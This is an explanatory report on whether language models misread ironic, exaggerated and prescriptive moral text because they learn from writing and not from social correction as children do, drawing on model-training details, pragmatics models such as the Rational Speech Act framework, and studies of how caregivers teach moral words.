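# Do Language Models Misread Human Moral Text Because They Do Not Learn as Children Do?

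## What misreading moral text means, and how children and language models learn

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns from an enormous collection of writing, much of it about right and wrong, including novels, sermons, advice columns, court reports and arguments on internet forums. Children learn moral language from people who praise, scold, tease and correct them, and they see the faces that go with the words. This difference might matter because people often don't mean a moral remark exactly as they word it. A learner that met such remarks mainly in writing might misread them, perhaps in a consistent direction, for example by taking jokes literally or mistaking what people preach for what they do.

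### Four kinds of moral text

Priya has cooked for eight people and washed up after them while her brother Dan watched television. As he puts on his coat, she tells him, "Thanks for your help." She is being ironic, saying one thing while conveying a contrasting attitude. A competent reader understands that Priya thinks Dan should have helped, that she cares about sharing work fairly, and that she expects him to notice the rebuke. Someone who took her words literally would think she approved of Dan's behaviour, and so would misread her values.

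A columnist writing about a minister's disgrace remarks that "everybody lies". The remark is hyperbole, a deliberate exaggeration that conveys a feeling. The reader learns that the columnist thinks lying is common, is tired of the pretence that it isn't, and may be inclined to forgive the minister, but not that the columnist approves of lying. In form, the remark states a descriptive norm, meaning what people usually do, but people usually doing something doesn't make it permissible.

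"A good person always keeps promises" states what people ought to do, which psychologists call a prescriptive or injunctive norm. It doesn't describe how often people keep their word. The writer values reliability but would very probably excuse a man who missed a lunch because he was driving a neighbour to hospital. The ideal still influences behaviour, though. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the values the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, that people sometimes keep a promise even after circumstances have turned against it, because they value being the kind of person who does. A reader can therefore misread the statement about promises as a statistic or as a rule with no exceptions.

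The last example is a novel whose heroine is a thief. She is witty and loyal to her friends, and the narrator clearly likes her. Most readers conclude that the novelist admires nerve and loyalty, and perhaps has little sympathy for the bankers the heroine robs, but not that the novelist wants readers to steal. Some novelists do mean to defend their criminal characters, and readers may have to finish the book to tell.

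In each case the reader has to work out what the writer means by the words, and pragmatics is the study of how people do that. In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) quotes the linguist Gerald Gazdar's old formula that pragmatics is meaning minus truth conditions, or whatever meaning is left after settling what would make the sentence true. Gvoždiak's own emphasis is on language as a socially embedded tool for action. That suits moral remarks well, because people use them to rebuke, excuse and encourage, and the evidence for which one a speaker is doing (such as who did the washing-up) very often lies outside the sentence.

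### Three errors that can come apart

"Misreading" covers several different failures, and the novel about the thief can illustrate them all.

A model makes an error of interpretation when it is given a text and misunderstands what the writer meant. For example, someone pastes in a chapter and asks what the novelist thinks of stealing, and the model wrongly answers that the novelist recommends it. The model may still treat theft as wrong in every other conversation, and its answer may exactly match its mistaken internal picture of the novelist.

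An error of learning occurs when training on a text gives the model a belief or disposition that the text, properly understood, does not support. A model can make this error even if it interprets the text correctly. Suppose a developer trains a model on a few hundred novels of this sort. Afterwards, the model can correctly explain what each author meant, but it is more likely than before to excuse shoplifting when a user mentions it in passing.

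In an error of report, a model's output about a moral matter differs from its internal representation of that matter. The representation consists of numbers that the model computes between its input and its output, from which researchers can sometimes work out how it has classified something. For example, an enthusiastic fan of the novel might ask whether the heroine did anything wrong. The model represents the robbery as wrong, as it did before any training on novels, and represents the author's attitude correctly, but it answers that she did nothing wrong.

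These failures call for different evidence. A quiz on what authors meant can catch errors of interpretation, but a model with a perfect score may still have picked up an unwarranted disposition from its training. Researchers have to compare the model before and after training on the texts in question to detect such a disposition, and have to examine its internals to detect an error of report.

### How a language model learns

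Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released with its data and code, provides the fullest public record of each stage of a model's training. Commercial developers disclose much less, so this report uses Olmo 3, with some caution, as a stand-in for their models.

Training begins with pretraining. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) defines a generative model as a family of probability distributions with adjustable parameters, which training adjusts until the model's distribution is close to that of the data. For text, this means the model reads "Thanks for your" and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The procedure does not label sentences as sincere, sarcastic or fictional, so that information, if it is available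 at all, comes from the surrounding text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

A base model has been through pretraining only and is not yet an assistant. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico illustrates this by giving two versions of one small model the same message, in which someone feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version continues the message as if it were the start of a document, while the version with further training responds to it as a question from a person.

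That further training is called post-training, and it usually starts with example answers that the model learns to imitate. Olmo 3's reasoning model had about 2.3 million of them, a large share written by other language models. It was then trained on 200,000 pairs of answers to favour one answer over the other. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer in each pair from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. They assumed the large model would generally do better, and nobody compared the answers pair by pair.

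The model got feedback on its own answers only in the last stage, reinforcement learning. It wrote a group of answers to the same prompt, and each received a score. For mathematics, a program checked the result against a known solution and gave 1 or 0. For code, programs ran tests. For general chat, which made up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts, a second language model gave a score between 0 and 1. The training signal, called the advantage, is an answer's score minus the average score of its group. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.5 and the best answer has an advantage of 0.3. That 0.3 applies to every token in the answer, so if the best answer misses somebody's sarcasm in its second sentence, training reinforces that mistake too.

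Other developers' methods vary, but the order of the training stages changes little. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists the same stages in the same order. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes automatic checks for tasks with an objective answer and, for other tasks, a reward model, which is a model trained to predict ratings. Those ratings can come from people or from models. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a common way to align behaviour with human preferences. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data that include rankings of responses.

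Pretraining and post-training also overlap somewhat. Olmo 3 saw some instructions and worked reasoning before post-training began, and Anthropic has trained Claude on model-written stories and documents that resemble pretraining text. But *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the Olmo 3 family's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of what pretraining used. The difference in time is smaller. Everything up to the finished base model took about 47 days and post-training took 9, including repeated runs to find good settings.

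### The first ten years of a child

Children learn from far less language than models do. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates that a young child hears between 100,000 and a million words a month. At that rate, a child would hear 12 to 120 million words in ten years. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) gives an older estimate of about ten million words a year, which would put the ten-year total near the top of that range. Even allowing for tokens being shorter than words, Olmo 3 was pretrained on tens of thousands of times as much language.

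Children instead have people who answer them. *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* (Eulau and Hirsh-Pasek, 2024) reviews a study of 11 countries in which mothers most often replied within two seconds of the child's utterance. Good replies concern whatever the child is looking at or holding, and adults deliver them in the exaggerated melody they use with babies. Infants grow frustrated when an adult stops responding. *Human turn-taking development*, another review, describes three-month-olds as most likely to connect a mother's response with their own action if it comes within a second. These measurements are from infancy and do not show that older children get such quick replies. But moral talk soon enters the same exchanges. *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development* (Ramezani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses recorded family conversations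 that include the utterance "go out and tell your father you're sorry", which implies that the child has wronged the father and that he is nearby.

| | Child, birth to ten | Model, pretraining | Model, post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of language | Roughly 12 to 120 million words | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) | About 45 billion tokens (Olmo 3 family) |
| Who responds | Parents, siblings, teachers, friends | Nobody; the next token of the text serves as the answer | Programs, judge models, human raters |
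| How soon | Often within seconds | At every token | After a whole answer, late in training |
| Tone and face | Present with the words | Only as writers describe them | Usually reduced to a score or a ranking |
| Consequences | A hurt friend, a punishment, a quarrel made up | Parameters move towards the text | Parameters move towards answers that rate well |
| Own stake | Wants affection, trust and company | None established | None established |

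Models get a great deal of feedback, though the table could be misread to mean that they get none. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but only on how well it predicted someone else's writing. Feedback on the model's own answers comes late, and from raters rather than the people a misjudged remark would hurt. The pretraining text also contains many scoldings and apologies, so models do encounter social correction, but it is directed at other people.

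The last row is the least certain. Askell and colleagues say it is deeply uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning interests that count. They think shaping a model has something in common with raising a child, but that a developer has much greater influence than a parent, and also a commercial incentive.

### What would show that the learning path is the cause

If tests found that models misread moral remarks, the cause would still be unknown. A model might fail because it is small, because the question was badly worded, or because its raters rewarded bland answers.

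How models learn can be a candidate explanation only if their errors are systematic, meaning that they lean in one direction. A test might present a hundred ironic remarks, each with one intended, one literal and two irrelevant readings to choose from. If a model misses thirty and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three readings, it is guessing. If 28 of the thirty are literal errors, which are wrong answers that take a non-literal remark at face value, the errors are systematic and need an explanation.

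The errors also have to be absent, or at least smaller, in people who learned language socially. Adults misread sarcastic messages too, and children take years to understand irony, so a model's score means little until people have taken the same test. Even a large gap would not show that social learning explains the difference, because children differ from models in many other ways. They have bodies and voices, and they hear far fewer words than models are trained on. Frank notes that children also mature, which models do not. He says his own comparison of the two rests on statistical fit and involves no causal manipulation.

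The strongest evidence would be a change in a model's errors when its training changes. Researchers can repeat a training run with one thing altered, which nobody can do with a childhood. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on at most 100 million words, already provides a setting for this. Its rules, described in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), allow a second model to stand in for caregivers or peers and respond to the learner in words or with numerical rewards. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same text, give only one of them such a partner, and test both on irony. A careful version would also give the other copy the partner's comments as plain text. Otherwise, an improvement might come entirely from the extra information in the comments rather than from their being replies.

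If a model trained only on text read irony as well as adults do, that would show that the skill does not require live correction. A failure would be less informative, since the model might have lacked size, data, or something else that children have. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps narrow down the cause of an error. If the base model reads a remark correctly and the post-trained version does not, the error comes from the example answers or ratings used in post-training, not from pretraining. If the errors fade when developers train a bigger model on more of the same sort of text, the lack of a social childhood cannot be the whole explanation.

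## Theories of why a text-trained system might misread, and why it might not

Dan infers that "Thanks for your help" is a rebuke by combining the dictionary meanings of the words with things he already knows, such as who did the washing-up. Whether a system trained on text could make the same inference depends on what the inference requires and whether writing provides it.

### From the words to the meaning

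The classic account comes from the philosopher Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He starts from the idea that conversation is normally a joint activity in which people expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. He calls this the cooperative principle and divides it into maxims, which say that speakers should give enough information but not too much, avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

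Sometimes a speaker breaks a maxim so openly that the hearer can't put it down to carelessness or deceit. Grice's term for this is flouting. In his example of irony, a man's close friend has betrayed one of his secrets to a business rival, and the man remarks "X is a fine friend" to people who know all about it. They can see that he doesn't believe this, and he knows they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless he must be getting at something else, and the most obviously related claim is the opposite one. What he gets across in this way is a conversational implicature. (For hyperbole the paper offers the line "Every nice girl loves a sailor" and no analysis at all.)

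A hearer works out an implicature from five things: what the words conventionally mean and whom they refer to, the cooperative principle, the context, other background knowledge, and the assumption that speaker and hearer share all of this and know that they do. Dan has all five, while someone who finds Priya's sentence on a scrap of paper has only the first and perhaps the second.

Grice also asked why people expect each other to follow the maxims. One explanation, which he found dull, is that they learned to do so as children and never lost the habit. He hoped to show that anyone who cares about exchanging information and influencing others has good reason to talk this way, though he wasn't sure he could. Childhood matters much less if he was right, because a system that could reason about people's goals might then work out what a cooperative speaker would say without having acquired the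 habit.

Grice's account doesn't fully explain how listeners understand irony. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, a lorry driver stuck in a blizzard tells his dispatcher in sunny Denver that the weather's lovely. She may not know about the blizzard, in which case the remark isn't obviously false to her. Even if she does know, she can infer from its falsity only that he means something else. He could be speaking metaphorically about how well he is getting on with his partner in the cab. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, add that Grice never explains why it would be rational to say the opposite of what you mean.

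Another objection in the encyclopedia entry is that people use irony and exaggeration in private journals, where there is nobody to cooperate with. So these figures of speech don't depend on a live conversation, even if people first learn them in one. This is mildly encouraging for a learner that has only text.

### A listener who reasons about the speaker

The Rational Speech Act model, or RSA, replaces the maxims with probabilities. A literal listener, written L₀, believes whatever the words literally say. A speaker, S₁, chooses words according to how likely they are to give that literal listener the right idea. A pragmatic listener, L₁, hears the words and reasons backwards to the meaning that would have led a speaker to choose them. In the notation of Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, the basic model is:

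S₁(u | m) ∝ L₀(m | u) · e^(−C(u))

L₁(m | u) ∝ P(m) · S₁(u | m)

Here u is the utterance, m is the meaning, C(u) is the effort the speaker needs to produce the utterance, and P(m) is how probable the meaning was before anyone spoke. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities come from calculating the right-hand side for every option and scaling the results to add up to 1.

This version cannot account for exaggeration. If a sentence is literally false in some situation, the literal listener gives that situation a probability of zero. A speaker in that situation would therefore never choose the sentence, so the pragmatic listener rules the situation out too. *(RSA)²* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds in general. A pragmatic listener who hears "the weather is amazing" during a blizzard must conclude that the speaker is enjoying the blizzard.

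Kao and colleagues made two changes. They split the meaning into a state of the world, s, and the speaker's feeling about it, a. They also gave the speaker a goal, g, which is to be informative about one of these without caring about the other:

S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ Σ L₀(s′, a′ | u) · e^(−C(u))

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ Σ P(s) · P(a | s) · P(g) · S₁(u | s, a, g)

The speaker's equation sums over every combination of state and feeling that matches the true one in the respect the speaker cares about. A speaker who only wants to convey annoyance therefore succeeds if the literal listener believes the speaker is annoyed, however wrong that listener is about the facts. The listener's equation sums over the possible goals, because the listener doesn't know which one the speaker has.

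The researchers tested this on remarks such as "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars". They first asked people how likely various prices were for kettles, watches and laptops, and how likely a buyer would be to find each price too high. They put those answers into the equations and compared the output with other people's interpretations of the remarks. The correlation was 0.968 for the price that listeners inferred and 0.775 for the feeling, though people also agreed less with one another about the feeling.

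### "Everybody lies" in numbers

The columnist's remark about the disgraced minister works the same way. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a reader initially assigns a probability of 0.59 to only some people lying often, 0.40 to most doing so and 0.01 to all doing so. The chance that the columnist is upset about lying is 0.2 in the first case, 0.6 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Before reading the remark, the reader therefore puts the chance that she is upset at 0.59 × 0.2 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.37.

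The columnist could write "some people lie", "most people lie" or "everybody lies". Each is literally true in exactly one of the three cases, and none takes her any effort. She is equally likely to want to convey the fact or her feeling.

If she wants to convey the fact, she writes "everybody lies" only if everybody does. If she is upset and wants to convey that, she chooses among the three remarks in proportion to how upset each would make her seem to a literal listener (0.2, 0.6 and 0.9). These weights add up to 1.7, so she picks "everybody lies" with probability 0.9 ÷ 1.7, or 0.53. If she is not upset and wants to convey that, the weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and the probability is 0.1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.08.

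The reader now scores each combination of fact and feeling. "Most people lie often and she is upset" gets 0.40 × 0.6 × ½ × 0.53, or about 0.064. "Everybody lies often and she is upset" could have produced the remark under either goal, so it gets 0.01 × 0.9 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.53), which is still only about 0.007. The six scores add up to about 0.126, and dividing each score by that total gives the reader's conclusions. The table compares them with the conclusions of readers who lack something.

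| Reader | Only some lie often | Most do | All do | Columnist is upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remark | 59% | 40% | 1% | 37% |
| After it, considering both goals | 39% | 55% | 6% | 80% |
| Taking the words literally | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Considering both goals, but with no idea how common lying is | 8% | 17% | 74% | 90% |
| Considering both goals, but believing lying is rare (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) | 77% | 16% | 8% | 70% |

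The competent reader learns mainly that the columnist is upset. She also learns a little about the world: the probability she gives to "most" rises from 40% to 55%, but the probability she gives to "all" rises only from 1% to about 6%. The literal reader judges the columnist's mood quite well but is wrong about people in general.

A correct reading takes both background knowledge and a model of what speakers are trying to do. A reader who assumes that people only ever report facts may know that universal lying is improbable, but can see no other reason for writing the sentence and so ends up at 100%, like the literal reader. A reader who understands that columnists vent, but does not know how common lying is, ends up at 74%. Kao and colleagues found the same with statements about kettle prices. Their model read "1,000 dollars" literally when it did not allow for speakers having different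 goals, and when it treated all prices as equally likely, it no longer reproduced the way people spot exaggeration.

The same reasoning might extend to "A good person always keeps promises". A speaker could be describing how people behave or expressing what she admires, and a reader who only allows for descriptions would take the sentence as a claim about how often good people keep promises. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments were about prices.

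To interpret irony, a model must also represent arousal, meaning how strongly the speaker feels, whether pleasantly or not. Kao and Goodman first gave their model only positive and negative feelings. It could then handle exaggeration, but when a speaker under a blue sky called the weather terrible, it interpreted her literally. In that model, a happy speaker had no reason to say "terrible", because the word conveyed nothing true about her. Kao and Goodman then added arousal, which gave her a reason, since "terrible" and "amazing" both suggest strong feeling. She could use either word to convey that she felt strongly, and the listener could infer from the weather whether the feeling was good or bad.

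To test this, they had 49 people rate nine pictures of weather and say how a person looking at each would feel. Another 59 judged what a character meant by a comment on the same pictures. On a scale of irony, people rated the comment "terrible" 0.90 for one sunny picture and 0.15 for one of bad weather, and the model's readings came close to theirs. Those readings depended on the words as well as the weather. When the speaker called a glorious day "ok", the model's reading was that she found the weather middling.

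Priya's remark fits this account fairly well. Her warm thanks suggest strong feeling, and Dan's evening in front of the television shows what kind of feeling it is. But she might also say it very quietly, in a flat voice, which the equations don't include.

Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues object that researchers have to draw up the list of possible feelings and motives afresh for every setting. In one of their examples a teacher says of a pupil who failed her entrance test, "This one is really sharp." He might be frustrated, or joking, or checking whether the head teacher is listening. Their version leaves motives out and adds a hidden variable r for the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as literal, ironic or hyperbolic:

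L₀(m | c, u, r) ∝ f_r(c, m, u) · P(m | c)

L₁(m | c, u) = Σ L₁(m | c, u, r) · P(r | c, u)

The function f_r scores from 0 to 1 how well a meaning fits the words in context c under that strategy. If the strategy is irony, "the weather is amazing" said in a blizzard scores 1 for the meaning "terrible" and 0 for "amazing". The listener works out a reading under each strategy and averages the readings, weighting each by how likely its strategy is.

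This matched people's readings of the weather remarks slightly better than the model that included feelings did. But it depends heavily on P(r | c, u), the probability that the speaker is being ironic. In the weather experiment, the researchers took that probability from human participants, so people had already done the hardest part, which was judging whether a remark was ironic.

When the researchers took that probability from a small language model instead, the method evidently became too ready to read sincere remarks as ironic. The task was to choose what a speaker meant in 50 short scenes, half of them ironic. The probability of the right answer rose from 0.48 to over 0.8 on the ironic scenes. On the sincere ones it fell from 0.95 to 0.77 in the best-performing version, because the model gave sincere remarks only a 55% chance of being sincere. The researchers also tried removing the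 model's expectations about what a person in each scene would be likely to mean, and the probability of a right answer dropped by about two-fifths. The layered reasoning about speakers had contributed little, which they attribute partly to the alternative remarks they generated, many of which were literal paraphrases of one another. The language models had only seven or eight billion parameters and are well out of date, so the scores matter less than how heavily the method depended on background knowledge.

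### Why text might not be enough

The oldest doubts are about meaning in general. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's. In a more recent version by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps the undersea cable between two English speakers stranded on separate islands, learns the patterns of their messages, and begins to impersonate one of them. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for urgent help with a bear, because it has never encountered a bear or anything that could be used as a weapon against one. Gvoždiak points out that such arguments extend to pragmatics, because if pragmatics builds on the literal meaning of sentences, a system that lacks literal meaning must lack pragmatics too.

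The octopus might misread a moral remark because it never learned what a rebuke is, or because it can't see what is happening in Priya's kitchen. A person given only the sentence can't see into the kitchen either, so only the first problem would result from how the octopus learned.

Tone of voice is a better candidate for something a model misses when it learns from text. Speakers often mark irony and exaggeration by intonation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. When a child hears friendly words in an unfriendly voice, the voice can show that the speaker doesn't mean them literally. After enough of these examples, the child can manage some cases from the words and the situation alone. Writing often has nothing that does the same job as the voice. The linguist Tobin observes in *Irony Is Difficult* that people tend to overestimate how obvious their sarcasm is, especially in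 writing. A model's training text must therefore include many ironic remarks whose writers left too few clues for any reader to recognize the irony.

Another theory is that children learn to interpret people partly because they have something at stake. A child who has wanted an apology knows first-hand one reason why people say "thanks for your help" sarcastically. A child who misses the point may also hear it again, more sharply, a minute later. Having a stake therefore gives the child both an example of human goals and a motive to interpret them correctly. But this is a weak argument that a stake is necessary. The equations require a listener to know what speakers want, but not to have any wants of their own. The model that interpreted kettle prices much as people do had no stake in the outcome. Researchers wrote in its knowledge of goals, however, so its success leaves open whether a system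 could get that knowledge from reading.

The last argument is that people write about moral ideals more than they record ordinary behaviour. A school puts up a notice telling children not to run in the corridor, but nobody records how many run. Sermons, codes of conduct and eulogies also state ideals, while people rarely write about the promises they only half keep. A system that treated frequency in text as frequency in life would therefore overestimate how well people behave. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, accept something like this premise but regard it as an advantage. They argue that many people have done horrible things in the name of good values, and that what people write about how things ought to be is a better guide than what they do.

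The premise is only half right, because text probably overrepresents outrages as well as ideals, and underrepresents the ordinary conduct in between. News reports, court records and crime novels focus on wrongdoing, and a bank clerk who goes thirty years without stealing anything gets no coverage. Whether ideals or outrages are more overrepresented on a given subject has to be measured.

If ideals do have the stronger influence, the resulting error is easy to mistake for a failure to understand exaggeration. The last reader in the table understands columnists perfectly and recognises "everybody lies" as an overstatement, but believes lying is rare and so still comes away 77% confident that only some people lie often. An error of learning (a rosy picture of human conduct) causes an error of interpretation in the opposite direction from taking the words literally.

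### Why text might be enough

Novels, advice columns and forum threads contain both ironic remarks and what happened after them, and pretraining scores a model on predicting what follows. Suppose that in a novel, Dan goes red and picks up a tea towel after Priya's remark. A model that interprets the remark as a rebuke might give that continuation a probability of 0.5, and one that interprets it as sincere thanks might give it 0.05 (the numbers are again invented). The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it is 0.69 for the first model and 3.00 for the second. Training will therefore favour anything inside the model that helps to tell rebukes from thanks.

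Other kinds of moral text also come with discussion of how to interpret them. People have argued for centuries about the exceptions to commandments. Reviewers of the novel about the thief say whether they think its author was on her side. A narrator can also state what a speaker was thinking, or that she spoke sarcastically, which a child at the dinner table isn't told.

There are many such stories. *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) gives an estimate of roughly 60,000 works of fiction in Books3, a collection that Meta used in training its Llama models. They included romances and fantasy novels as well as prize-winners. Elkins suspects that developers value books partly because fiction concentrates patterns of human behaviour and emotion that are hard to find elsewhere, though she grants that the court records revealing the collection don't show this. She also thinks current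 models are unreliable at reinterpreting early details once later chapters have changed their significance, which the thief's story may well require.

According to Gvoždiak's summary, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that words get their meaning from the norms a community follows in using them. Those norms leave traces in what the community writes, and a language model can in principle learn them from those traces.

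Pock and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the case and apply it to morality. They hold that a concept like fairness consists of its connections to other things, such as effort and reward, impartiality, and the complaint "That's unfair!" A community settles those connections over a long history, mostly in language, so they argue that a model trained to predict an enormous and varied body of that language will pick them up. On this view, lacking a body is not a handicap and may even help, because a body would tie the model to one individual's experience of a concept that everyone shares. They conclude that models grasp morality "in concept" before any post-training.

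They admit that communities with strong oral traditions leave few traces for a model to learn from. More damagingly, they concede in their appendix that language models fail to prioritise contexts and can hold several contradictory readings of a term at once. That may help a model capture a whole society's concept of fairness, but Dan has to settle on one reading of a sentence from his sister. The argument gives some reason to think that a model has learned what fairness is, but much less reason to think that it would recognise that Priya is complaining about unfairness. It also doesn't rule out errors of learning, since a model that has absorbed every value system in its training text might act on any of them.

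The argument from prediction also has gaps. It only works where someone wrote down the reaction, and plenty of sarcastic posts get no reply. Training rewards predicting what people did, so if Dan in the novel beams and says "You're welcome", the model does best by predicting his mistake. A model can also lower its penalty without understanding the remark, for instance by learning that apologies often follow "thanks for your help" when the word "dishes" is nearby. This shortcut would look like comprehension, but it would fail when Dan had done the dishes and the thanks were sincere.

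### What each side should expect to find

If text is enough for a model to learn to read moral writing, it should make fewer errors as it sees more text, and the remaining errors should include both irony taken literally and sincere remarks taken for irony. If models misread because they lack a social life, the errors should persist even with more text, and more of them should be overly literal readings.

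The most informative tests supply the clues that writing usually leaves out. For example, a researcher can tell a model that Dan watched television all evening and that Priya's voice was flat, then ask what she meant. Anyone who thinks text is enough should expect the model to do about as well as people who read the same description, while anyone who thinks the model missed something in learning should expect it to do worse, because it still can't use the clues it now has. If people and models both fail on the bare sentence and both succeed on the full description, then the failures came from the missing clues and not from the model's lack of a childhood.

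A third difference is how much familiarity matters. A learner that depends on recorded reactions should be good at well-worn forms like "a fine friend" and worse at jokes from communities that write little down. It should also often misread a familiar phrase when the situation reverses its usual meaning. A learner that has acquired a model of people's goals should understand the phrase nearly as well there as in its usual setting.

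The argument about ideals predicts a different error from literal misreading. Two questions can distinguish them: how common does the columnist believe lying is, and how common is it actually? A model that takes exaggeration literally will answer that she believes everybody lies. If a model has instead been trained on too many sermons, it will recognize her exaggeration but underestimate how common lying is.

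The two sides would predict different results from a BabyLM experiment with two otherwise identical models, one that gets replies from a partner and one that gets the same comments as plain text. Anyone who thinks text is enough should expect both models to read irony equally well.

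## How caregivers teach children moral words and rules

Whether a language model would gain anything from a partner who answers it depends on what children gain from such partners. Transcripts of family conversations and films of mothers stopping toddlers from hitting people show part of what children gain.

### Moral words at home

Ramezani and colleagues searched about a million utterances from CHILDES, a public archive of conversations between children and their caregivers. The children were one to six years old and lived in English-speaking North American families. The researchers looked for roughly 2,000 words that psychologists link to five "moral foundations": care and harm, fairness and cheating, authority and subversion, loyalty and betrayal, and purity and degradation. Because some of these words also have non-moral meanings, such as "fair" for a place with rides, people recruited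 online judged 1,371 sample utterances in context, and software extended their judgements to the rest.

At age one, more than 95% of the children's moral talk was about care and harm. Two-year-olds said "help", "hug", "safe" and "hurt". Talk of fairness and cheating grew to over 10% by age six, and talk of authority grew to 5% by age five. Talk of loyalty and betrayal never passed 2%.

The adults' talk followed a similar order, but that doesn't show that the children copied it, because both were talking about the same things, such as grazed knees and shared toys. Adults talked more about fairness, while children talked more about cheating and used "fair" mainly in complaints such as "it's not fair". Adults also said "should" and "must" far more often. Children seem to take words that adults use for instruction and use them in their own quarrels.

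From an early age, children mentioned purity and degradation more often than fairness and cheating, but nearly all the degradation talk was about physical dirt, as in "nobody wiped the germ off". Purity talk was almost entirely religious words such as "praying" and "church", and made up only about 0.8% of moral talk at age six. The researchers justify counting talk about dirt by arguing that a child who had never learned about dirt would struggle with more abstract ideas of contamination. They may be right, but counting moral words in this way can easily overstate the amount of moral teaching.

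Ramezani and colleagues also tested how much a machine could learn from this talk. They trained simple classifiers on the children's moral utterances, then used them to identify which of adults' tweets, Reddit comments and everyday social rules were morally relevant. Classifiers that took word meanings only from the family recordings scored between 49% and 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Scores on tweets rose to 62% and 63% when the word meanings came from large collections of adult text. The researchers consider it remarkable that so little talk generalises at all. But the effect is tiny, and the method can't show how much there is to learn from the talk, because these classifiers average the words in a sentence and so lose information such as who hit whom.

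### What mothers insist on

A transcript also leaves out how insistent the adult was. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* (Dahl, 2016) reports home visits to 26 families in the western United States. Observers filmed each family for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most families again at 19 and 24 months. Every child had an older sibling present. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis sorted 1,861 occasions on which a mother stopped or criticised the child, about ten an hour.

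| | Harming others | Danger to the child | Mess or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasions | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Interventions that were physical | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Commands that were direct ("Don't hit your brother") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother softened the rebuke when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother compromised or gave way | 3% | 7% | 10% |
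| Child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

The clearest difference is that mothers comforted an already upset child in about half of the cases about mess, but hardly ever when the child had hurt someone. About 90% of mothers distracted less and gave in less over harm than over other things. The result for physical intervention is weaker, since only 43% of mothers individually showed it. The difference in giving in between harm and danger could be due to chance.

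The seriousness of the injury doesn't explain the pattern, because the dangers to the child were on average worse than the harm the child did to others. Dahl offers two other reasons. Parents can prevent falls by putting a gate across the stairs, but they have no similar device to keep a child from hurting a sibling. Toddlers also learn from falling off the sofa, but biting someone doesn't hurt them, so they depend on other people's reactions to learn that it is wrong.

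These children's mothers intervened almost nine times as often over mess as over harm, so a learner who only counted corrections would wrongly conclude that spilling juice is worse than kicking. The way the mothers corrected their children shows which rules matter more. Some of this is in the wording, such as the difference between "Don't hit your brother" and "Do you want to put the phone down, honey?" A learner that has only text could pick up that difference, but most writing does not record what adults say to toddlers.

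Caregivers convey the rest through touch and tone of voice. Dahl notes that mothers show more anger over harm than over danger or mess, and cites two studies he carried out with colleagues. One reported that mothers' tone depends on the kind of transgression, and the other that tone influences how young children respond to a prohibition. These findings bear less directly on irony than they might seem to, because when a mother forbids hitting, her tone matches her words. Someone who reads only the words loses the emphasis but not the meaning. When Priya thanks her brother, her tone contradicts her words.

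### Hitting and pyjamas

A parent may use much the same words to tell a child not to hit and not to wear pyjamas to school. Children still come to treat the two rules differently, and the psychologist Elliot Turiel devised the standard way of showing this. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had earlier thought that young children consider whatever adults forbid and punish to be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel tested their view by describing a misdeed and asking whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country, and why.

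Turiel counts a child's judgement as moral if the child says, for example, that pushing someone off a swing would be wrong anywhere, even if a teacher allowed it. A rule about wearing pyjamas is conventional if the child thinks the teacher's permission makes wearing them acceptable. Children usually explain moral rules by the harm done, and conventional rules by custom, authority or the threat of punishment.

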